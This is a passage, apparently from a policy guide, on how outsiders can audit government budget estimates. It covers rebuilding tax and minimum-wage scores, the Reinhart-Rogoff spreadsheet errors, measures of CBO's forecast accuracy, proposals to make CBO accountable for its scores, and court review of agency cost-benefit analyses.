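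A reader can narrow the problem down with arithmetic. Raising the deduction from 20 to 25 percent makes it a quarter larger, and a quarter of Yale's $70.1 billion cost for the existing deduction is $17.5 billion, which matches the Yale model's estimate for the reform in 2027. A quarter of PSL's $62.0 billion would be $15.5 billion, but the PSL model gives only $6.0 billion. The law limits the deduction for high earners partly by the wages their businesses pay. If PSL's imputed wages are low, which anyone with access to both data files could check, many owners may already be at that limit and gain nothing from a higher percentage.

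The gap on capital gains is harder to explain. The Yale model estimates a loss of $220 billion and the PSL model $122 billion. The Yale model assumes an elasticity of −0.62, so people sell more assets when the tax rate falls, while the PSL model assumes by default that they do not respond. Using the same elasticity in both models would widen the gap. Cutting the rate from 20 to 18 percent is a 10 percent cut, so with no response, revenue from these gains falls by 10 percent. With Yale's elasticity, people realise about 6.2 percent more gains and revenue falls by only 4.4 percent (0.9 × 1.062 = 0.956). Giving the PSL model Yale's elasticity would therefore reduce its loss to very roughly $54 billion, while setting Yale's elasticity to zero would increase Yale's loss.

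The Congressional Research Service concludes that the difference probably comes from how each team estimated capital gains when it built its data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the two models' estimates for taxing all gains and dividends as ordinary income differ by only 2 percent. Perhaps the two datasets have similar total gains but different amounts in the 20 percent bracket.

For Social Security tax, the code explains most of the disagreement. Removing the income cap raises the tax that employers pay on high salaries. The Yale model assumes that employers keep total pay constant by cutting wages and benefits, so workers owe less income tax. JCT and CBO make a similar assumption, but the PSL model does not. This accounts for most of the $374 billion difference in lost income tax, which is part of a total gap of $460 billion. An auditor who finds an assumption like this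 can check whether employers really do cut wages instead of looking for an error in one of the models.

The service expects the open models to come closest to JCT on broad features of the tax code, such as rates and income thresholds. The results support this for rates, but the evidence is weaker for thresholds because the models differ by 23 percent on the one reform that mainly changes thresholds.

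### Other open models

Open-source models can depend on restricted data. To repeat the comparison, an outsider needs the 2015 public use file, which the IRS restricts and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) is not allowed to share. The PSL model also runs on a public census survey, but the results differ, and CRS recommends that option only for learning how the model applies tax law. According to the Policy Simulation Library's *Tax-Calculator* page, users can also enter their own households, which requires no tax file.

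Four other tools are useful for different checks:

- TAXSIM, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calculates federal and state income tax for households that a user describes. It lets an outsider check whether another model applies the tax law correctly, and PSL uses it for this purpose.
- OpenFisca, which began in the French government, is software for writing tax and benefit law as code. Its rules can carry dates and links to legislation, so an auditor can compare the code with the law.
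- PolicyEngine, a nonprofit whose software grew out of OpenFisca, runs a website covering the United States and Britain. A user who cannot program can change a tax rate or benefit and see the effect on one family, on the budget and on poverty.
- EUROMOD, which the European Commission maintains, covers every EU country in a common framework. An auditor can use it to test whether a reform would have similar effects elsewhere. Its British offshoot, UKMOD, is open source, and the Scottish Parliament's research service uses it, according to Society in Silico's *The Tax Model Wars*.

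An auditor can use TAXSIM to check whether a model calculates one family's tax correctly, but not whether the model's sample represents the right number of such families. The auditor therefore has to check the tax rules and the sample separately.

### Rebuilding a minimum wage report

Outsiders who rebuild an estimate spend much of their time guessing what the original analysts did. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues propose avoiding this guesswork through open policy analysis, which has three principles. Open output means naming a preferred estimate and showing how it changes with the main assumptions. Open analysis means explaining every method and assumption. Open materials means publishing the data and code, as far as the law allows, so that others can reproduce the whole report with little effort. Hoces de la Guardia's team built a website for Saez and Zucman's wealth tax estimate, where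 readers can change the tax rates or the assumed amount of tax avoidance and immediately see the new revenue total.

They also want policymakers to see a single final output, in a format fixed before the results are known, while staff examine the underlying assumptions. This would make it harder for politicians to quote only the numbers they like. But it could make an uncertain estimate look reliable to policymakers, so the output they see should include the range of plausible results.

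*How Transparency and Reproducibility Can Increase Credibility in Policy Analysis* (Hoces de la Guardia, 2017), a dissertation, tests these ideas by reconstructing a 2014 CBO report on the minimum wage. CBO had estimated that raising the federal minimum to $10.10 an hour would eliminate about 500,000 jobs and raise pay for 16.5 million workers. Supporters of the increase cited the pay gains, and opponents cited the job losses. BITSS, a research transparency group at Berkeley, describes the project as reverse engineering in *The Effects of Minimum Wage Increase on Employment and Family Income* and notes that CBO did not officially endorse it.

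The effect on jobs depends on how many workers the increase affects, how much their wages rise and how strongly employers respond, according to the Congressional Budget Office. In its simplest form:

Change in jobs = affected workers × elasticity × percentage rise in wages

CBO took an elasticity of −0.1 for teenagers from published studies and used a third of that for adults. Those studies average the effect over all teenagers, most of whom earn more than the minimum wage, so CBO multiplied the elasticity by 4.5 to apply it to the workers directly affected. It based that multiplier on wage data going back to 1979.

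The reconstruction produced a loss of 120,000 jobs, compared with 500,000 in CBO's original, and total wage gains of $59 billion, compared with $31 billion. When Hoces de la Guardia replaced the factor of 4.5 with one calculated from the reconstruction's own data, the job losses fell to almost zero. The reconstruction and the original both show a net gain of $2 billion for the economy, but the reconstruction appears to have taken that figure from CBO, so the match is not evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

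None of this proves that CBO made a mistake, because its report did not identify the 11 occupations it treated as tipped or detail how it corrected unreliable wage data. Higher wages also have to be paid for through lower profits or higher prices, and CBO gave figures for how these losses fell on rich and poor families without explaining how it had calculated them. Hoces de la Guardia did not present the exercise as a test of whether CBO was right, reasoning that analysts working to tight deadlines often have to make arbitrary assumptions. The exercise mainly produced a list of what CBO would have to disclose before anyone could run such a test.

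### What a working file reveals

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of rich countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1 percent a year since the Second World War. A budget plan that the House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited this research as evidence that high debt harms growth.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, assumed Herndon had made a mistake and took about a month to be persuaded otherwise, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put historical data online but had not said exactly which series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet.

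*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) used the spreadsheet to closely match the published figures and trace how they were calculated. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries. The spreadsheet also omitted early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which the original paper did not disclose. Finally, it gave each country equal weight, however many years the country had spent with debt above 90 percent of GDP. Average growth above that threshold was 2.2 percent when all the data were included and each year had equal weight.

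The famous formula error alone lowers the average only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. The omitted years and the country weights each have the same effect alone, but together they lower it to 0.3 percent because of New Zealand. With four years missing, the only year left for New Zealand with debt above 90 percent of GDP was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent, a figure miscopied into the summary as 7.9. That one year counted as much as 19 years of British data. Restoring the missing years raises New Zealand's average to 2.6 percent and the seven-country average by 1.5 percentage points.

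Only some of these problems are plainly errors. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula mistake but defended their weighting. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 similar years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere. Growth was still lower when debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP, at 2.2 percent, than in the next-lower debt group, at 3.2 percent. The correction removed the sudden collapse in growth that had frightened people but left a smaller difference that economists could still debate.

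### Correct code and different answers

If Reinhart and Rogoff had published their spreadsheet in 2010, someone would probably have found the formula error within weeks. Sharing and checking code is much less useful for settling disagreements over method.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 73 research teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams first reproduced an earlier study, then designed their own tests and submitted their plans before running them. The organisers checked each team's code, and some teams changed their results after the organisers found mistakes or could not reproduce the original numbers.

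The results still varied widely. About a quarter of the 1,253 statistical models showed that immigration significantly reduced support, 17 percent showed that it significantly increased support, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams reached 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. The organisers recorded 107 common decisions about data and method, but these and the researchers' characteristics explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the numerical results. Teams with more expertise did not agree more closely.

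In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the survey asked about six policies, from pensions to housing, and the teams measured immigration in different ways. Most estimates were also close to zero, in line with the earlier study, so Engzell thinks the project might count as a successful replication. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They say they were not trying to find the best test or replicate earlier findings.

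Engzell is right that a vague question can lead to different answers, but answers can also differ when the question is much more precise, as it is in a cost estimate. The proposal to raise the pass-through deduction to 25 percent leaves almost nothing to interpret, yet two careful teams produced estimates that differ by a factor of three.

Preparing the data may matter more than choosing the method. For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 teams estimate the same effect three times, first with few constraints, then with a shared research design, and finally with data the organisers had cleaned. The shared design did not bring the estimates closer together, largely because teams did not follow it exactly. The middle half of the estimates spanned 4.0 percentage points with the shared design alone and 2.4 points when teams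 also had the cleaned data. Differences in sample size almost vanished in the last stage. An auditor who receives only the cleaned dataset therefore cannot check some of the decisions that matter most.

### How to read a failed replication

Someone replicating an official estimate should usually copy its data, baseline and elasticities first and make independent choices later. If the two estimates differ in all of these, a gap between their results is almost impossible to explain. The replicator should also decide in advance how close the results must be to count as a match, because it is tempting to accept any result after seeing it. The threshold might be 5 percent for a change in tax rates and 20 percent for a provision that relies on imputed data.

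If the numbers don't match, the first explanation to check is an error in the replication, which is what Pollin first suspected. The next is that the two estimates cover different things, such as calendar years and fiscal years, or different versions of a bill.

After that, it helps to compare the two models under current law. The Yale and PSL models project about 9 percent less income tax revenue than CBO does because they leave out items such as taxes on estates and trusts. The omission has little effect on their estimates of reforms that don't affect those items, because the same revenue is missing from the projections with and without the reform, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But if a model has too few high earners, that error will also affect any estimate of raising the top rate.

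The replicator can then change one input at a time to match the original and record how much of the gap each change closes. The order of the changes can affect these amounts, because inputs interact. In the Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet, three problems that each lowered calculated growth by 0.3 points on their own lowered it by 2.2 points together.

Some gaps will remain because the original analysts did not disclose an input, as with CBO's tipped occupations. The replicator should then name the missing input and report that outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate. That is a fair criticism of the report, but showing that the estimate is wrong would take evidence of a particular mistake.

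## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Outsiders who cannot rebuild an estimate can still compare it with what later happens. CBO makes this easier by reviewing its budget projections after each fiscal year. The reviews mainly test its baseline, and the record goes back four decades. Cost estimates for individual laws are much harder to test.

### Four measures of error

An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, the usual measures are:

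- Mean error = Σeᵢ / n
- Mean absolute error = Σ|eᵢ| / n
- Root mean square error = √(Σeᵢ² / n)
- Coverage = number of outcomes inside the stated range / n

The table applies them to CBO's deficit forecasts for seven fiscal years, each made a few months before the year began. The errors come from CBO's reviews, as listed in *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical report by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open spending records. The last column uses an invented range of 1.4 percentage points on either side of the forecast. Based on CBO's long-run errors, a range meant to contain two-thirds of outcomes would be roughly that wide.

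| Fiscal year | Error (% of GDP) | Absolute error | Squared error | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2020 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 2021 | +3.9 | 3.9 | 15.21 | No |
| 2022 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2023 | −3.9 | 3.9 | 15.21 | No |
| 2024 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | Yes |
| 2025 | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Average | +0.1 | 1.6 | 4.7 (square root: 2.2) | 5 of 7 |

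The mean error is almost zero because the large overestimate for 2021 and the large underestimate for 2023 cancel out. It measures bias, a tendency to miss in one direction, and an unbiased forecaster can still make large errors. To judge accuracy, CBO uses measures in which overestimates and underestimates cannot offset each other. The mean absolute error gives the average size of a miss, here 1.6 percent of GDP. The root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses, so the errors for 2021 and 2023 raise it to 2.2 percent.

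Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's ranges, and it tests whether those ranges are the right width. Five of seven outcomes fell inside, or 71 percent, which is close to the intended two-thirds, although seven forecasts are too few to prove much. If only a third of outcomes fell inside such ranges, the forecaster would be overconfident.

Percentage errors can mislead if the denominator changes. CBO divides errors in revenue and spending by the actual amount, while some critics divide by the forecast. In 2002, CBO complained that testimony about its record had switched between the two denominators. CBO divides deficit errors by GDP because even a small error would be a very large percentage of the deficit in a year when the budget nearly balanced.

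### Naive forecasts and rivals

Whether an average miss of 1.6 percent of GDP is good depends on how hard the deficit was to predict. One test is to compare the forecast with a naive one, which follows a simple rule such as assuming that next year will be the same as this year. The child benefit in the earlier example cost $193 million in its first year. Suppose the state budget office forecasts $200 million for the second year and the cost turns out to be $205 million. The office misses by $5 million, while copying the first-year figure would have missed by $12 million. The ratio of the office's error to the naive error is 0.42. If the ratio stayed above 1 over many years, the state would get more accurate forecasts from the naive rule than from its budget office.

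The other test is to compare a forecast with others of the same thing made at about the same time. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) compares the agency's economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the White House and with an average of about 50 private forecasts. If all of them missed a recession, the likely cause is missing information more than a flaw in CBO's model. For deficits, CBO found that its near-term errors were similar to the administration's. That is mildly reassuring about CBO's methods, but the same unexpected events may have caused both sets of errors.

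### The forecast for 2025

CBO's June 2024 projections, adjusted for laws passed later, showed the government collecting $4.9 trillion and spending $6.9 trillion in fiscal 2025. The actual amounts were $5.2 trillion and $7.0 trillion, according to CBO (2026). CBO underestimated revenue by more than it underestimated spending, so its deficit forecast was too high.

| Error in the forecast for 2025 | Revenue | Spending | Deficit |
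|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | −$334 billion (−6%) | −$121 billion (−2%) | +$214 billion (0.7% of GDP) |
| June 2024, without customs duties | −$216 billion (−4%) | −$121 billion (−2%) | +$95 billion (0.3% of GDP) |
| January 2025 | −$203 billion (−4%) | −$102 billion (−1%) | +$101 billion (0.3% of GDP) |
| January 2025, without customs duties | −$89 billion (−2%) | −$102 billion (−1%) | −$13 billion (under 0.05% of GDP) |

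Customs duties brought in $195 billion, compared with the $76 billion CBO had forecast in January. CBO had based that forecast on the tariffs in place on January 17, 2025, and the new administration began raising them in February. Under an agreement with the budget committees, CBO does not guess at policies that an administration has not officially proposed.

The $76 billion was plainly wrong as a prediction of revenue, but it may have been a nearly perfect estimate of what the January tariffs would have raised if they had stayed in place. Nobody can find out. Lawmakers need estimates that hold policy fixed when they measure the effect of a bill. If CBO had assumed higher tariffs in January, a bill to write those tariffs into law would have appeared to raise little or no money.

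When CBO reviews its past forecasts, it adds the estimated effects of new laws to the old forecast before measuring the error. It counts unexpected actions by the administration and the courts as errors because their effects are hard to separate from everything else. Taking out customs duties corrects for only one of these actions. Lower immigration probably also reduced tax receipts in 2025, and the Internal Revenue Service let some Californians affected by disasters pay their taxes after the fiscal year ended. An auditor who removes only the item that makes the forecast look worst will overstate its accuracy, so it is best to report the error with and without that item, as CBO does.

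The $13 billion error in the last row also makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because CBO underestimated both revenue and spending by about $100 billion and the two errors nearly cancelled. An auditor can learn more from the individual lines. In the June forecast, for example, CBO underestimated Medicaid spending by $66 billion because enrollment and the cost per enrollee were both higher than it expected. It also underestimated income tax revenue by $163 billion, probably in part because share prices rose much faster than it expected.

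### Forty years of baselines

CBO's deficit forecasts for 1985 to 2024 missed by an average of 1.1 percent of GDP, and about two-thirds of them were too high. The mean absolute error was 6 percent for revenue and 3 percent for spending. CBO overestimated spending about three-quarters of the time, which counts against the belief that it habitually hides the cost of government.

The averages combine forecasts that differ greatly in difficulty. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) typical error is 1 percent for Social Security, which has stable rules and a predictable number of recipients, and 18 percent for corporate income tax. In 2009, CBO's forecast for that tax was more than twice what the government collected. The worst recent year overall was 2023, when the deficit was about twice the $1.0 trillion CBO had projected.

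Forecasts are also less accurate for later years. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* puts the average overestimate of revenue at 1.2 percent for the year after a forecast and 5.6 percent for the forecast's sixth year. Scores usually cover ten years, so they rely heavily on the less accurate part of the baseline. CBO publishes data and code so that others can verify this record or measure it differently.

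### Why a good baseline does not vouch for a score

A bill's score is the difference between projections with and without it, so an error that affects both largely cancels out, as with the items missing from the Yale and PSL models. If official forecasters underestimate taxable income by 6 percent, their revenue forecast will be too low by hundreds of billions of dollars, but their score for a $100 billion tax increase will be too low by only about $6 billion. Conversely, a state could forecast its total spending to within 1 percent and still be badly wrong about how many parents will claim a new benefit.

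CBO's baseline projections get a clear test every autumn, when the Treasury closes its books, but most of its cost estimates for legislation never do. The main exceptions are estimates for laws that create a new programme or use a separate account. Elmendorf listed several while he was CBO's director.

| Measure | CBO's estimate | Later figure | Error (% of later figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit, to 2013 | $552 billion | $358 billion | +54% |
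| 2009 stimulus, spending to 2012 | $519 billion | $555 billion | −6% |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, to 2012 (12 laws) | $199 billion | $208 billion | −4% |
| Spectrum auctions under a 1997 law | $25 billion | About $17 billion | +50% |
| Spectrum auctions under a 2005 law | $25 billion | About $32.5 billion | −23% |

Two estimates were too high and three were too low, which is roughly what one would expect if CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. But five examples chosen by the agency's own director cannot rule out bias.

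The Medicare drug benefit, Part D, shows how much an auditor can learn in a favourable case. Drug spending had been growing unusually fast when CBO made its estimate in 2003, and the agency assumed growth would stay above its long-term trend for most of the decade. Growth slowed even before the programme began in 2006, probably because many patents expired and few new drugs appeared. Enrolment was also lower than expected, by 12 percent in 2012, according to CBPP's *CBO Findings Refute the Medicare Part D Myth*. CBO had assumed people would join at the same rate as in the part of Medicare that covers doctors' bills, where enrolment is automatic, but people have to sign up for the drug benefit. The analyst in the child benefit example made the same mistake.

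CBO concluded that slower drug spending and lower enrolment explain nearly all of the gap. Some supporters of Part D instead credit competition between the private plans that run it. Hoadley's *Medicare Part D Spending Trends* examines both sides of the dispute. The slowdown in drug spending began before the plans were operating, so competition cannot have started it, though it may have helped later. Even with a separate account for the programme, nobody can observe what the same drugs would have cost under a different design.

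The auditor also has to choose the right estimate to test. CBO estimated that the whole 2003 Medicare law would cost $395 billion, its drug provisions $409 billion, and Part D itself $552 billion. The two lower figures probably subtract savings elsewhere in the budget, mainly in Medicaid, which had been paying for some of the same drugs. Comparing Part D's actual cost with $395 billion would make the forecast look much better than it was.

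A study from the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found that CBO substantially underestimated the savings from three major health reforms, including the 2003 law. The study compared predicted spending with actual spending, so its savings figures include the effects of everything else that reduced costs, including expiring patents. The comparison is good evidence that the spending forecasts were too high, but weaker evidence that the reforms caused the difference.

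### Two harder cases

Only part of CBO's forecast for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, can be tested. CBO reviewed two kinds of spending that it could identify: Medicaid for people the law made newly eligible, and subsidies for private insurance. Its 2010 estimate was 14 percent too high for 2014 and 2015 combined, and 43 percent too high for 2016. For the first two years, CBO came much closer than Medicare's actuaries, RAND or the Lewin Group, a consultancy. For 2016, its error was about as large as their average error.

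CBO's coverage forecast was nearly right. In 2010 it predicted that 92 percent of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016, and a national survey found that 90 percent did. But its subsidy forecast was badly wrong, so its accuracy on coverage was a poor guide to its accuracy on subsidies. The Supreme Court had also changed the law in the meantime by letting states refuse the Medicaid expansion.

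Some people who had always qualified for Medicaid enrolled only because of the publicity around the Affordable Care Act, and their records look the same as other enrollees'. CBO had to estimate this group's cost, so about a tenth of the 2016 "outcome" it used to compare its forecast with rivals' was itself an estimate. The law also changed Medicare payments and several taxes. CBO says the law's total effect on the deficit cannot be identified, so its dispute with Holtz-Eakin over the law's cost can never be settled.

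The forecast for the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is even harder to judge. JCT originally estimated that they would cost about $270 billion over ten years. OpenTheBooks reports that the official projection had risen to about $786 billion by 2024, though it takes that figure from the Tax Foundation and applies it to a later period. Most of the credits had no overall cap, so the cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them. Some of the increase came from decisions made after the law passed, including stricter emission standards that were expected to increase sales of electric cars.

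The upward revision is strong evidence that the first estimate was too low, but both figures are forecasts. The actual ten-year cost will never be known, because the 2025 reconciliation act ended many of the credits early. Adding up the credits claimed before then would not isolate the law's effect, since credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars already existed in 2022.

### What the critics compare

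OpenTheBooks concedes that CBO's routine forecasts are generally accurate and argues that the agency fails on expensive, politically important laws. This suspicion is reasonable, and CBO's good record on baseline forecasts does not rule it out. But much of the group's evidence consists of two CBO estimates that measure different things.

The largest example OpenTheBooks gives is a "trillion-dollar miss" on the Affordable Care Act. In 2010, CBO put the net cost of expanding coverage at $788 billion for 2010–2019, and in 2012 it published a figure of $1.76 trillion for 2012–2022. The main provisions began in 2014, so the first estimate covers six years of full costs and the second covers nine. If the cost were the same every year, the second total would be 50 percent higher even if CBO had made no error. OpenTheBooks mentions the different periods but presents the whole gap as a miss. The later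 figure also appears to be a gross cost, before subtracting penalties and other offsets. Similarly, the group says the cost of the 2021 child tax credit "spiked" from $109 billion to $185 billion, but the second figure is for a later proposal to extend the credit.

The outcomes OpenTheBooks does cite suggest that CBO overestimated the cost of the Affordable Care Act's coverage provisions. The government spent $694 billion on insurance subsidies and a related programme from 2014 to 2024, compared with a 2014 projection of nearly $1 trillion. The Medicaid expansion cost $873 billion, compared with a projected $802 billion. If the periods match, the combined cost was about $200 billion less than CBO had projected, even though pandemic rules kept more people on Medicaid.

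The group has a better case on the 2009 stimulus. CBO expected an extra $25 a week in unemployment benefits to cost $39.2 billion and later raised that estimate to $64 billion. Elmendorf attributes the stimulus law's higher spending on unemployment benefits to a weaker recovery than CBO had forecast. Here an error in the economic forecast did carry over into a cost estimate, because the number of people claiming benefits depended directly on the economy.

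Missing records can also make a forecast look like a failure. CBO estimated that extra funding for tax enforcement in the Inflation Reduction Act would raise $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. Representative Clyde put the actual figure at $1.3 billion, or 18 percent of the forecast. In its reply, CBO pointed out that the $1.3 billion came from specific initiatives aimed at high earners, and that the tax agency had not tracked everything the extra funding brought in. CBO had already lowered its projections because of delays in hiring auditors, so the original estimate was probably too high, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

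### Reviews in Britain and of regulations

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's official forecasts since 2010, must by law assess their accuracy at least once a year. Its forecast evaluation reports break down each miss by cause, such as later policy changes, errors in the economic forecast and errors in the tax and spending models. That method would count the new US tariffs of 2025 as policy changes, and forecasters would have to explain the rest of the error. The reports have also led to corrections. In October 2017, after repeatedly overestimating productivity growth, the OBR announced in that year's evaluation that it would lower its assumption.

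Regulators also forecast the costs of their rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compares 28 of these forecasts with what happened. Most concerned environmental and workplace safety rules in the United States. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. This evidence suggests that regulators overstate costs more often than they understate them, contrary to what industry groups often claim.

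Regulators tended to overestimate the total cost of a rule because they overestimated how much pollution it would remove, partly because some companies did not comply. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. A rule that removes less pollution than expected costs less but also does less good, so an auditor who checks only the costs may wrongly conclude that the rule did better than expected. The 28 rules may also not be typical, since they were all rules that somebody had already studied after the fact.

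### One number or a range

Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" to describe forecasts that hide their uncertainty, with CBO's scores as a leading example. He argues that Congress has agreed to treat these scores as accurate whether or not they are. He proposed that CBO publish a range for each score and pick one number within it where budget rules require one. He also retells a story, possibly invented, in which President Lyndon Johnson rejected an economist's range and demanded a single number.

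CBO has accepted part of the argument. It sometimes uses its past errors to publish ranges that have a two-thirds chance of containing actual economic growth or deficits. Its guide to uncertainty in cost estimates (CBO 2025) describes six common sources of uncertainty, from vague legal language to unpredictable events. Manski was one of three outside reviewers who commented on a draft. But CBO still gives a single number for each score, citing delay and a lack of data.

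CBO can base a range for the deficit on 40 years of errors, but it has no such record for scores because so few have a measurable outcome. Any range for a score would rest largely on judgement, but that is still better than no range if the analyst explains the judgement. For a 2023 railway safety bill, CBO assumed about 80 spills of hazardous material a year at an average of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million. It could easily have added that 40 spills would cost $9.2 million and 120 would cost $27.6 million.

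Speed is a weaker excuse for not reporting uncertainty, since the OBR rates the uncertainty of each estimate of a new tax or spending measure. Its ratings run from low to very high and depend on the quality of the data, the difficulty of the modelling and how unpredictable people's responses are. In late 2025 a member of Congress asked CBO for something similar, citing the "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence levels that intelligence agencies use. CBO explained why it does not calculate ranges, but it did not explain why it could not give verbal ratings like these.

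### The CBO Scoring Accountability Act

In April 2025, Representative Andy Barr and 18 other House members introduced the *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025). For ten years after a major law passed, CBO would have to publish an annual comparison of the law's costs and revenue with earlier estimates. CBO would also have to explain why any provision differed from its estimate by 10 percent or more. The bill defines a major law as one that changes spending or revenue by at least 0.25 percent of GDP in a year, currently about $75 billion.

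The National Taxpayers Union's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates* supports the bill, arguing that there is little formal review when a law's cost differs from its forecast. That is largely true of scores, though not of baselines. Regular reviews would also prevent CBO and its critics from each choosing the examples that suit them.

The bill requires CBO to compare "actual costs" with its estimates but does not say how to measure them. CBO could easily measure the cost of a new programme with its own account. For a change to an existing tax or to Medicare, it would have to estimate what would have happened without the law, and then compare one estimate with another. The 10 percent threshold is also low, because three of the five estimates in Elmendorf's list would have exceeded it, and so would a typical forecast of corporate income tax.

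The CBO Scoring Accountability Act would require other agencies to give CBO the information it reasonably requests, but that would not have helped with tax enforcement, because the tax agency never tracked the full amount. Congress could fix this more easily by writing record-keeping requirements into each major law before it takes effect. The bill went to the House Budget Committee and has not had a vote, according to PolicySoup's page on it. It faces the same deadline as the Show Your Work Act.

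The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers* describes a harsher proposal from the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members. It would require a new vote on many spending programmes whenever their cost exceeded CBO's estimate by a set percentage. This would subject programmes to new votes because of errors in the economic forecast. Unemployment benefits cost more than estimated when a recession is worse than forecast, so Congress would have to vote on whether to keep paying them just as more people needed them.

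## Challenging a cost-benefit analysis in court

A company or group harmed by a new federal rule can ask a federal court to strike it down, and the dispute often turns to the agency's cost-benefit analysis, an estimate of the rule's good and bad effects, expressed in money where possible. People challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which does not cover Congress or its staff, so nobody can sue over a CBO score. Cecot and Viscusi's *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2015) traces the general requirement for cost-benefit analyses to 1981, when President Reagan ordered one for every rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. White House staff review these analyses before a rule comes out, but judges see only the ones that somebody challenges.

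### From public comment to a ruling

An agency first publishes a proposed rule and opens a docket, a public file of the material behind it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must summarise its data, methods and main legal interpretations, and put everything the proposal relies on in the docket on the day it publishes the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Anyone can then comment. An outsider who finds an error should report it at this stage, because judges are very reluctant to hear a technical objection that nobody raised with the agency.

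After the agency issues the final rule, opponents can petition a court, often a federal court of appeals, to review it. The court normally holds no trial and takes no new evidence. The judges rely on the rulemaking record, which contains the material the agency had when it decided, so a study published a month later is usually too late.

Judges ask whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about car safety, usually called *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said a rule fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

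None of these requires a judge to decide whether the estimate is right. Suppose a federal agency justified a rule with the 80 percent claim rate from the child benefit example, and a parents' group commented that the rate came from a programme that paid families automatically. If the agency ignored the comment, a judge might well strike down the rule. If it gave a sensible reason to expect 80 percent anyway, the judge would probably accept the figure, even if most economists preferred 70.

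A court that finds a serious flaw can remand the rule, sending it back for the agency to fix, and can also vacate it, which cancels it. If the court only remands the rule, it stays in force while the agency fixes it. Judges decide whether to vacate by weighing how serious the flaw is against the disruption that cancelling the rule would cause. They can also leave a rule in place because an error made no difference. In *City of Portland v. EPA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national rules, refused to send back a drinking water rule because correcting the alleged errors would not have changed it.

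### When the analysis is open to review

The presidential order that requires these analyses says it gives nobody a right to sue. An agency that skips an analysis is accountable to the president, so anyone challenging the numbers in court needs another legal basis.

A legal challenge to a cost-benefit analysis usually rests on the law that authorises the rule. Some laws tell an agency to weigh costs and benefits, and a few forbid it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on common air pollutants, so a court cannot strike down such a limit over its cost estimate, however flawed. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit kept in place a Biden-era standard for soot, one of these pollutants, rejecting arguments that EPA had lacked the power to issue it (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

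Many laws say little about costs. But an agency that cites a cost-benefit analysis as a reason for its rule has to defend that analysis in court, and the D.C. Circuit has held that this applies even if the agency was not required to do the analysis. An analysis is part of the record even if the agency did not rely on it. In 2012 the same court struck down graphic warnings on cigarette packs partly because the Food and Drug Administration's analysis had found no statistically significant evidence that they would reduce smoking.

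In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2009, for example, the Court had let EPA compare costs and benefits under a water pollution law because the agency's reading of the law was reasonable. Judges would now have to decide for themselves whether the law allowed the comparison. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, expect the change to bring closer scrutiny of economic analyses. The effect on the numbers in those analyses is indirect, because *Loper Bright* did not change judges' deference to agencies on facts and forecasts.

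### Asbestos, board elections and mercury

*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) is probably the most detailed judicial audit of a cost-benefit analysis. EPA had banned most uses of asbestos under a law that told it to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court based in New Orleans, struck down the ban. Cecot and Viscusi list what it found:

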